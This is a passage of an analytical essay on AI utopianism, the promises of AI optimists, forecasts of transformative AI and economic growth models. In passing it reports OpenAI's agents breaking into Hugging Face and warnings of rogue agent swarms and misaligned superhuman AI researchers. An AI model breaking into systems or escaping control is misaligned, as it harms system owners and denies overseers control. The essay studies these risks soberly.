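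Kelly thinks every invention brings new problems, as ships bring shipwrecks, and that the improvement lies in the range of choices people have. Three hundred years ago most people could be farmers and perhaps blacksmiths or bakers, and now they can be mathematicians or web designers. He thinks a world without problems would be boring and stop progressing, because friction drives progress.

That objection to utopia isn't very strong. Suits's players create their own obstacles, so people don't need cancer or poverty to keep them busy. Sand adds that stagnation is much less objectionable if people have chosen it or have achieved everything than if someone imposes it on them.

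As a goal, though, protopia avoids nearly all of Popper's objections. People don't have to agree on an ideal, no generation has to suffer for a later one, and small steps make it easier to see what went wrong. It is close to Popper's own proposal, except that Kelly wants to increase people's options, while Popper wanted to reduce their misery.

Kelly says that more powerful inventions create more powerful problems, and that AI will create the greatest we have ever had. Improving by 1% a year for centuries is no use if one problem is big enough to end the progress. Steady improvement can also lead to a poor outcome, just as a hiker in fog who always walks uphill may end up on a small hill and have to go down before she can climb higher. Each step in automation could likewise make life a little easier and people a little less necessary, until they become what Danaher calls moral patients without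 anyone having chosen it.

### Cave's humble utopianism

In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2026) argues that averting an apocalypse is not enough. If artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can) is going to transform society, Cave writes, people must decide which transformations they want. Cave draws on the disasters of the twentieth century to recommend a "pragmatic utopianism" of humility and hope, in which AI helps establish the conditions for human flourishing.

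Cave's humility makes him a piecemeal engineer by Popper's test, which is caution and readiness for surprises. Aiming at conditions also reduces disagreement over ends, because a government can provide health care, education and free time without telling anyone what to do with them. These are much the same as Popper's hospitals and schools.

Cave's approach only partly avoids the quarrel, because people also disagree about what flourishing is. A strict religious community and a group of transhumanists would want different schools. Humility also depends on who holds power, and a humble founder's successors may not be humble. Popper feared a government that nobody could correct, so a humble utopian needs elections, courts and a free press that will still work when leaders are no longer humble.

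### A narrow target

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that merely surviving with a decent society would waste most of what is possible. His 2025 essay series, *Better Futures*, uses a model that multiplies the chance of survival by how well things go if we survive. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and would then achieve 10% of the value of the best future it could reach, the expected value is 8% of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, while perfecting the future of a surviving humanity would raise it to 80%. The second gain is 36 times as large, although this calculation doesn't account for how hard each is to achieve.

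MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse defend low figures like this 10%, even for a world of peace and plenty, by arguing that a near-best future is a narrow target. A civilisation could get almost everything right and still lose most of the possible value through one moral mistake, such as mistreating conscious machines or animals on a vast scale. Moderate failures could also lose most of the value if it depends on several factors that multiply. Six factors, each at 70% of its best level, would give 0.7⁶, or about 12%, of the possible value. Our ancestors made enormous moral mistakes, including slavery, that many of them didn't recognise, and we have no good reason to think we are the first generation to make none.

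The range of futures that count as near-best depends on one's theory of value. It is fairly wide if a few billion free, healthy and happy people are about as good as a world can get, but very narrow if value keeps growing in proportion to the number of good lives, because a near-best future then requires using nearly all the resources within reach in nearly the best way. Most people have never considered which of these views they hold, and it would be strange to stake much on the answer now.

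Given this uncertainty, MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia" (from the Latin for "road"), a state of society from which people have a good chance of reaching a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The risk of catastrophe would be low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions only after careful reflection. Society can work towards this without knowing which future is best, just as a teenager can stay healthy, finish school and avoid prison without knowing what career she wants.

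Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists some steps in this direction. They include preventing anyone from using advanced AI to set up an autocracy, delaying decisions about who owns space, giving new global institutions an expiry date, and trying to slow down the "intelligence explosion". Popper would have approved of the expiry dates, because having to renew an institution gives people a regular chance to correct it.

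Viatopia has no blueprint of the final society, and changes of mind are its purpose rather than a threat to it. Popper's objection about sacrifice is harder for it to answer. He said that no amount of promised happiness and no number of later generations could justify making one generation miserable, whereas MacAskill's arithmetic gives most of the weight to those later generations. Viatopia requires much less sacrifice from living people than Stalin did, but it still requires some. If slower AI development delays a cure by ten years, patients it could have saved will die in those years.

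The delay also has to bind everyone. One country that settles space early, or one company that refuses to slow down, could close off options the rest were trying to keep open. Someone would need the power to stop them, and others would have to prevent whoever held that power from becoming an autocrat.

Keeping options open can't be a society's only rule, because the options include slavery and extinction. Even if it doesn't know where it is heading, it has to rule out some courses immediately, and it can start with those that lead to evils nearly everyone already recognises.

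## What do the optimists about AI promise?

MacAskill leaves open what the final society would look like. The people who build and finance AI have mostly been less reserved, and since 2023 several have published detailed accounts of the world they expect AI to bring.

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is the most combative of the optimists' texts. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, writes that everything good comes from growth, that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out, and that free markets are the best way to produce more of it. His "patron saints" include two pseudonymous accounts that helped start effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022. One of the accounts belonged to the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Effective accelerationists argue that nature favours whatever captures and uses more energy, and that markets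 and intelligence do this best. They want to speed both up, even if the minds that inherit the universe aren't human.

A month after the manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but wants to accelerate selectively, starting with technologies that help people defend themselves. He calls this d/acc, where the *d* can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy.

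Two of the accounts come from people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Sam Altman of OpenAI, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), expects intelligence and energy to become so abundant in the 2030s that, given good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

The left has its own versions of techno-optimism. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British writer Aaron Bastani argues that technology will end scarcity, and that capitalism can't work without scarcity. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy* (2026), James Hughes wants democracies to steer the same technologies and share the benefits as public goods.

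| | What good | How certain | Mechanism | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Nearly free goods, 50 billion people or more, life among the stars | Close to certain if nobody interferes | Markets and technology feeding each other | Governments and critics keep out of the way |
| Effective accelerationists | Ever more intelligence and energy use | Physics favours it | Competition | Nobody slows it down |
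| Buterin | A safer, richer world in which no one holds too much power | Possible, but AI could go very badly | Faster progress in vaccines, clean air and secure software | People deliberately favour defence |
| Amodei | Cures for most diseases, perhaps lives of 150 years | Fairly confident about biology, much less about poverty and democracy | Millions of AI researchers | People control the risks and share the cures |
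| Altman | Cheap intelligence and energy | Very confident about abundance | AI speeds up AI research, and robots build robots | Alignment first, then wide access |
| Bastani | Luxury for everyone and little work | Confident about the machines, less so about the politics | Automation, solar power, asteroid mining, gene editing, food without animals | People replace capitalism |
| Hughes | Plenty and human flourishing for all | Not inevitable | Public control of technology | Democratic movements defeat the tech elite |

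Andreessen and the effective accelerationists rely on competition to produce the good outcome, while Buterin and Hughes rely on people choosing it. The others are in between. Amodei, for example, thinks that market forces make AI and many of its benefits more or less inevitable unless the risks "derail everything", but that the size of those risks depends on what people do.

### Will markets deliver it?

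Andreessen argues for leaving inventors alone partly because the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. The rest goes to everybody else, so Andreessen calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic". But Nordhaus's figure is an average for the American economy over half a century, so it is a poor guide to any one invention. A company also doesn't bear all the harm it causes. If a company worth $100 billion causes a $2 trillion disaster, it can pay for at most 5% of the damage, so profit alone gives it far too little reason to be careful. Hughes calls the belief that profit-driven progress corrects itself a dangerous lie.

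Andreessen also claims that comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Comparative advantage is the principle that even someone who is better than you at everything can gain by trading with you, because each task takes time they could spend on another. That's true, but it doesn't determine how much you will earn. If an AI system can do a translator's daily work for a dollar's worth of computing, nobody will pay the translator more than a dollar a day for it.

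Amodei thinks that comparative advantage will protect jobs for a while, but that AI will eventually be so capable and cheap that the economy will have to be organized differently. He admits he doesn't know how. One possibility he suggests is a large basic income, which Andreessen says would turn people into zoo animals.

Andreessen's energy target would overheat the Earth. He wants to raise everyone to "the energy consumption level we have" and then multiply it by a thousand. Americans use about 9.5 kilowatts each, so eight billion people at that level would use 76 terawatts. A thousand times that is 76,000 terawatts, over 40% of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Andreessen's favourite source, nuclear fission, emits no carbon, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This much heat would warm the planet by more than 30°C, so the target makes sense only if people use most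 of the energy away from Earth.

Andreessen and Bastani both think technology will push the prices of most goods towards zero. Andreessen sees this as the triumph of the market, while Bastani thinks it breaks the market, since firms can't profit from goods that cost nothing unless the state keeps those goods artificially scarce, for instance through patents.

Both put too much weight on the cost of making one more copy. A film costs almost nothing to copy but a great deal to make, and solar power is nearly free only after someone has paid for the panels. Software companies have had tiny copying costs for decades and are among the most profitable firms in the world, so cheap copying doesn't make everything free to the customer, and it doesn't seem to be fatal to capitalism either.

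Mark Featherstone, reviewing Bastani's book for *Theory, Culture & Society*, objected that it has no theory of power or class conflict. This is a serious gap, because Bastani's plan depends on the owners of the robots giving them up or losing them. Howard Scott's technocrats had the same problem in 1933.

Even if physics favours whatever uses the most energy, as effective accelerationism claims, that gives nobody a reason to want more energy use. We put out forest fires, even though they release energy far faster than living forests do.

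Andreessen's most serious charge is that slowing AI down is "a form of murder", because people will die whom the AI would have saved. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (2026), the philosopher Sasha Mudd suggests that this sounds persuasive because a cured child is easier to picture than an abstraction like "loss of control over superintelligence". The promised good therefore feels more real than the danger, however likely each is. Mudd draws on Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima of a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine.

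Andreessen is right that delay can have victims. But if he counts deaths from delay, he should also count deaths from haste, and he doesn't try to estimate those. He lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a "demoralization campaign" and says nothing more about it.

Andreessen also denies being a utopian or having a political philosophy. Meyer (2023) disputes both denials in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is clearly right about the politics, since opposition to basic income and central planning is a political position. Andreessen's utopianism is more debatable, because he describes endless improvement rather than a finished society. That makes him a utopian of the "horizonal" kind that Danaher defends.

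### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's argument about biology is the most detailed of the group. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. From there the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI does a biologist's whole job. It plans experiments, directs lab robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, as well as analysing data.
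2. A few discoveries drive most of biology. Amodei guesses that about one a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress. CRISPR and cheap genome sequencing are examples.
3. More intelligence would bring these discoveries sooner. The same few researchers often make several of them, which points to skill more than luck. Many also came late. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but needed another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it.
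4. Many of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI researchers could work on hundreds at once.
5. The rate of discovery therefore rises at least tenfold, and 50 to 100 years of progress takes 5 to 10.

He doesn't think intelligence can do everything. Cells grow at their own speed, some data don't exist yet, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow things down, and physics sets limits that nobody can get around. So he expects a tenfold acceleration but doubts a hundredfold one.

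A formula from computing shows how tight such limits can be. If a share *s* of a project's time can't shrink, and AI does everything else *k* times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times as fast. When *s* is a quarter, the project can go at most four times as fast, however fast the AI works.

Amodei proposes to get around this by running many projects in parallel and using AI to shrink *s* itself. Running projects in parallel yields more discoveries in the same time but doesn't speed up any one of them, so it works well for separate discoveries and badly for long chains in which each depends on the last. If one round of experiments and trials takes at least two years, at most five rounds fit into ten years, and a cure that needs eight in a row will take longer than that, however many geniuses work on it.

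Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. More effective drugs can indeed be tested on fewer patients. The number needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many. His example is the Covid vaccines, which reached the public within a year.

But those trials were also quick because Covid was widespread. Pfizer's 43,000 volunteers produced the 170 infections the analysis needed in under four months. Trials of a drug against ageing might take decades to show that it works, unless researchers find a reliable early sign of ageing, as Amodei hopes. Safety testing also needs many patients, however brilliant the drug's designer is. Doctors must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand.

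The history of the drug industry is a harder problem for Amodei. *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Yet the sort of tools Amodei praises improved enormously over the same period. Chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many compounds a year, and the cost of reading DNA collapsed.

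Scannell and James Bosley offered an explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They calculated that the most important factor is how well a test in cells or animals predicts what will happen in people. A small improvement in this accuracy can help more than screening ten times as many compounds. Much of Amodei's forecast therefore depends on whether AI can build better stand-ins for the human body. He thinks it can, and he may be right, but that is a separate claim from saying that AI will be clever.

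His prediction that lifespans could double to 150 is weaker. He calls it "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. As he acknowledges, most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, and saving children doesn't slow ageing. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) found that life expectancy gains in the longest-lived populations had slowed since 1990. The trend therefore gives us no reason to expect a drug against ageing, though it doesn't rule one out.

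### Theorems and lungs

Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, and AI has made major progress on that in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to Live Science (2026).

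The limits Amodei lists hardly apply to mathematics, because nobody has to grow cells or recruit patients, and the checking is automatic. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that more intelligence brings discoveries sooner, which is one step of his argument, but they provide hardly any evidence about the other steps.

For the rest, the best example so far is rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the biological target and the molecule. On 9 September 2026, the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually determines whether regulators approve a drug. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI.

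The AI stage took about eighteen months and ended in early 2021. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well, in 2029 or 2030. About 85% of the project's time would then have come after the AI stage. With *s* = 0.85 in the formula, perfect AI at the design stage would make the whole project less than 20% faster. In an earlier trial, each patient took the drug for twelve weeks, or 2,016 hours, and no number of agents could produce that result in 88 hours.

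The case doesn't refute Amodei, because the project began with the AI of 2019 and his timeline starts only when powerful AI arrives. In that earlier trial, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while the placebo group lost 20. That result is encouraging but modest, and he is counting on drugs that work much better. But the case does rule out the popular inference that if AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, it will cure diseases within months.

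### Who should be in charge?

Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could spread to the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and says it would be a terrible moral failure if they didn't. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of $2,000 a person, it would take slightly more than 10 years.

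He is gloomier about politics. He sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy or peace, since it helps propagandists and secret police as much as anyone. In 2024 he proposed an "entente", in which democracies would secure a lead in AI, use it to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined them.

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked Amodei's entente plan in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, nobody can win a race to build one, and the entente gives every rival a reason to go faster. The plan depends almost entirely on the assumption that the democracies can control what they build, and Amodei has since come to sound much less sure of that.

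Altman's plan has a similar gap. He wants to solve alignment first, so that AI systems reliably act on what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025) he also favours moving towards individual empowerment as AI advances. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) accuses him of treating AI as if it had no downsides. That's unfair, because he has written that he expects whole classes of jobs to disappear.

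Mowshowitz makes a better objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, which is that Altman is trying to convince readers that things will be fine when by default they won't be. Altman gives the right order, alignment and then distribution, but he doesn't say what happens if superintelligence is ready before alignment is solved.

Buterin tries to reduce the need for anyone to be in charge. Clean indoor air, quick vaccines and software without security holes protect people without giving anybody power over them. But many inventions help attackers as well as defenders, since someone who understands a virus well enough to stop it may also know how to make it worse. Some dangers may also have no defence except not creating them, as Nielsen feared. In 2025 Buterin suggested that the world might need a way to cut its AI computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, which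 is a sensible precaution but far from decentralised.

Hughes would put democracies in charge. He thinks the left was wrong to abandon technology to billionaires, who can then promise energy and long life while their opponents offer only restraint. Andreessen would reply that central planners never have the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. That is a good argument against setting the price of bread, but it is weak against safety rules or public health care, which rich market economies have had for generations.

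A more serious worry is that AI may advance faster than legislatures can respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. By then, the important decisions may already have been made without democratic control.

### The builders ask for brakes

Amodei always said he took the risks seriously, but what he asks for has changed a great deal. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei), from January 2026, he described five dangers: AI with its own hostile goals, terrorists using AI, dictators or companies using it to seize power, mass unemployment, and upheavals nobody has foreseen. He thought "our odds are good" and wanted limited rules, with stronger ones if the evidence of danger grew.

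By June he was writing that the transparency laws and chip export controls he had supported were "not enough". In September he called for a slowdown and warned that the internet might fall to swarms of rogue agents in only six months, CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and asked Congress to impose a similar slowdown on every competitor, according to *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026).

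His critics point to Anthropic's conduct. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) argues that the company's trillion-dollar share offering and the technology's breakneck pace bring closer the catastrophe that the company claims to be averting.

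The arithmetic supports the critics. If AI progress were twice as fast as last year, a year with a complete six-week stop would still contain about 21 months of progress at last year's pace. But Amodei can fairly answer that a company that stops alone just lets the others take the lead, which is why he wants a law. The delay is best judged as a first offer in a negotiation.

Altman changed his position later. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Fortune (2026) reported that he was already looking past superintelligence to "the next thing". On 30 November, the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They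 said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

In principle, this fills the gap in *The Gentle Singularity*, because the companies would wait if alignment weren't ready. It is also the sort of deceleration that Andreessen calls murder, and it comes from Sam Altman, who had announced in June 2025 that the takeoff had started.

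"How far" is hard to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, predicting the next word is as uncertain as choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it has tended to fall smoothly as models grow.

But perplexity is an odd measure of distance from human ability, because people are bad at predicting text. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models did it better than humans, though those models couldn't have held down an office job. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan added that companies can also improve a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. That can make the model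 far more capable without making it any better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would push companies towards a kind of training whose gains perplexity doesn't measure.

Someone would also have to decide which safeguards are adequate. If the companies decide for themselves, each has a reason to be lenient, and an agreement among them wouldn't bind a company that refused to sign. Altman and Brockman would then need what Amodei is asking Congress for, and Congress is still at an early stage of considering it.

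## What do forecasts of transformative AI imply for optimism?

The limits that Altman and Brockman have proposed are urgent if AI far beyond human ability is a year away, but much less so if it is thirty years away, and forecasters disagree by about that much. They also disagree about how much such AI would change and whether people should welcome the change. Someone who says that AI will transform everything by 2030, and that this is exciting, has answered all three questions, but evidence for one answer is often not evidence for the others. We can learn little about economic growth from a test of what AI can do, and even a perfect growth forecast would not show whether people will live better.

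People hold every combination of views about when transformative AI will arrive and whether it will turn out well. Kurzweil expects human-level AI soon and a wonderful future after it. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects very capable AI even sooner but fears it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that "superhuman AI researchers", meaning AI that a company would rather have than the best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. They think companies are not on track to align it.

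In *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), the American think tank ITIF expects no upheaval soon and rejects Bill Gates's prediction that within ten years we won't need humans for most things. It is still hopeful, because it thinks AI might, with luck, help end a long slump in productivity growth. Acemoglu also expects little from the next ten years, but he fears that AI on its present course will widen the gap between owners and workers.

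| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029, then an escape from ageing | Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researchers in 2027, probably misaligned |
| **Late** | ITIF: no revolution within ten years, but welcome growth | Acemoglu: small gains within ten years, and more inequality |

The grid doesn't show how much AI will eventually change the world. ITIF and Acemoglu are in the bottom row because they expect modest effects over the next decade, which is compatible with enormous change by 2060.

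### The panel's date

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters". According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as AI that is on sale and costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. In each mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

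The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, and their median date was 2047.

Quoting these dates without the condition makes the milestone sound closer than the forecasts imply. If we treat the experts' median answers as one person's forecast, the chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

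Forecasts also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, though one would expect similar dates because occupations consist of tasks. The superforecasters' 2047 does little to confirm the researchers' 2047, because the two groups answered different questions under different assumptions.

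### METR's stopwatch

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures what they can do now. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI model attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises.
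4. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length *h* and, if *b* is 1, 80% of the time on tasks of length *h*/4. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and the AI usually works several times faster than a person.

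In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so it would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027, and more than a working year by November 2028.

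One can accept METR's 27 hours and still expect the panel's milestone in 2050, because the two concern different things. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the answer. METR compares the horizon to the work of a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work. The panel's milestone requires AI to beat very good professionals, at a limited price, in law, teaching, management and every other mainly non-physical occupation.

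METR has also begun to test work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, although Kinniment and colleagues found that AI is also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

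The panel's forecasts may still be too late. Its median expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and its median superforecaster expected this by 2028. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of just over three hours at the same success rate. If that task length doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach eight hours in about five months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also underestimated progress, as she acknowledges in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). This is a good reason to expect the software milestones earlier than the panel did, but a weaker reason to expect earlier dates for every other occupation.

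### How much does the trend prove?

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the current pace that would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

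An hour on the scale is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart could hide periods of faster and slower improvement.

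Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the whole chart is a bad guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their AI completes inside the companies. For the same models at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's models could reliably handle real tasks only up to about twelve minutes long.

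If the gap between the benchmark and real work stayed at 33 times, real work would lag by only about eighteen months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay could be many years. But four months is a short period for judging a trend, and some of the tasks that employees give to AI may be impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are.

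Lifland and colleagues rely mostly on other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Before this, even the member of the AI Futures Project with the shortest timeline had put only a 50% chance on superhuman AI researchers before 2029.

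This evidence concerns real research inside a company, so it partly addresses Naam's objection. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasts have also shifted. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Forecasts that move this much within two years are a poor basis for confidence in any particular year, including 2027, so it makes sense to plan for both an early and a late arrival.

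### Will AI research feed on itself?

AI that could do all AI research would not necessarily transform the economy. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) notes that experts disagree about whether such AI would have dramatic effects.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it fairly clear from METR's study of Anthropic that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He has become only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

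Davidson describes a loop in which better AI does more research, which makes AI better still. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. If a 10% improvement leads to a further 8%, then 6.4%, and so on, each gain is four fifths of the last, and the total never exceeds 50 percentage points. If each gain were instead six fifths of the last, the gains would keep growing until something else limited them.

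Computing power might get in the way. A million AI researchers can think of a million experiments, but they still have to share the same chips to run them. Davidson thinks Anthropic's doubled pace disproves the strongest version of this objection, that extra researchers would hardly help without extra chips. The doubled pace doesn't rule out chips becoming the limit later.

### From 30% a year to almost nothing

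Davidson also wrote one of the main studies of what such AI would do to the economy. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. The basic argument is simple:

1. In today's economy, extra machines add less and less, because they run out of people to operate them.
2. If AI and robots can do the people's jobs as well, a factory can build its own workforce, and extra machines keep adding as much as before.
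3. Output then grows at the return on machines times the share of that return that people reinvest. If a $10,000 robot earns $10,000 a year, and its owner spends 30% of this on more robots, the robot economy grows by 30% a year.
4. Some of the new workers do research, so the robots get better and the return rises further.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones give the standard reply to forecasts of explosive growth. If some essential tasks are hard to automate, they will hold back everything else. The formula for Amodei's laboratories also applies to whole economies. If AI does half of all work instantly and for free, but the other half is essential and stays as slow as before, output can only double. Over twenty years, that would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would be the largest boom any rich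 country has had, but not explosive growth.

Acemoglu's estimate is far smaller. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) he calculates how much AI will raise productivity over ten years by multiplying three numbers:

- AI could do or help with about 20% of the work in the American economy.
- Within ten years it will be profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work, which leaves 4.6% of all work.
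- In this work, AI reduces total costs by about 14% on average.

The product is about 0.66% over the decade. With some extra investment, output might rise by about 1%. Growth of 30% a year would multiply output by nearly 14 over the same period.

Most of Acemoglu's numbers come from the AI of 2022 and 2023, and they now look too low. If firms instead used AI for all of the 20% of tasks he counts as exposed to it, and it halved the cost of those tasks, the gain would be 10% over the decade, or about 1% a year. That is fifteen times his estimate but still far from explosive growth, because his method adds up savings on tasks people already do. It leaves out AI that makes scientific discoveries or builds more AI, which is the source of all the growth in the explosive forecasts. Acemoglu and the forecasters of explosive growth therefore disagree mostly about whether AI will be able to do those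 things, and better data on office work won't settle that.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI could eventually be as important as electricity, but argue that it will spread about as slowly. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. They expect the large effects to take decades because companies and governments can change only as fast as the people in them, however fast invention is.

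The case for expecting AI to transform the economy slowly rests partly on the history of electricity. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. At first, owners often replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took about two more decades.

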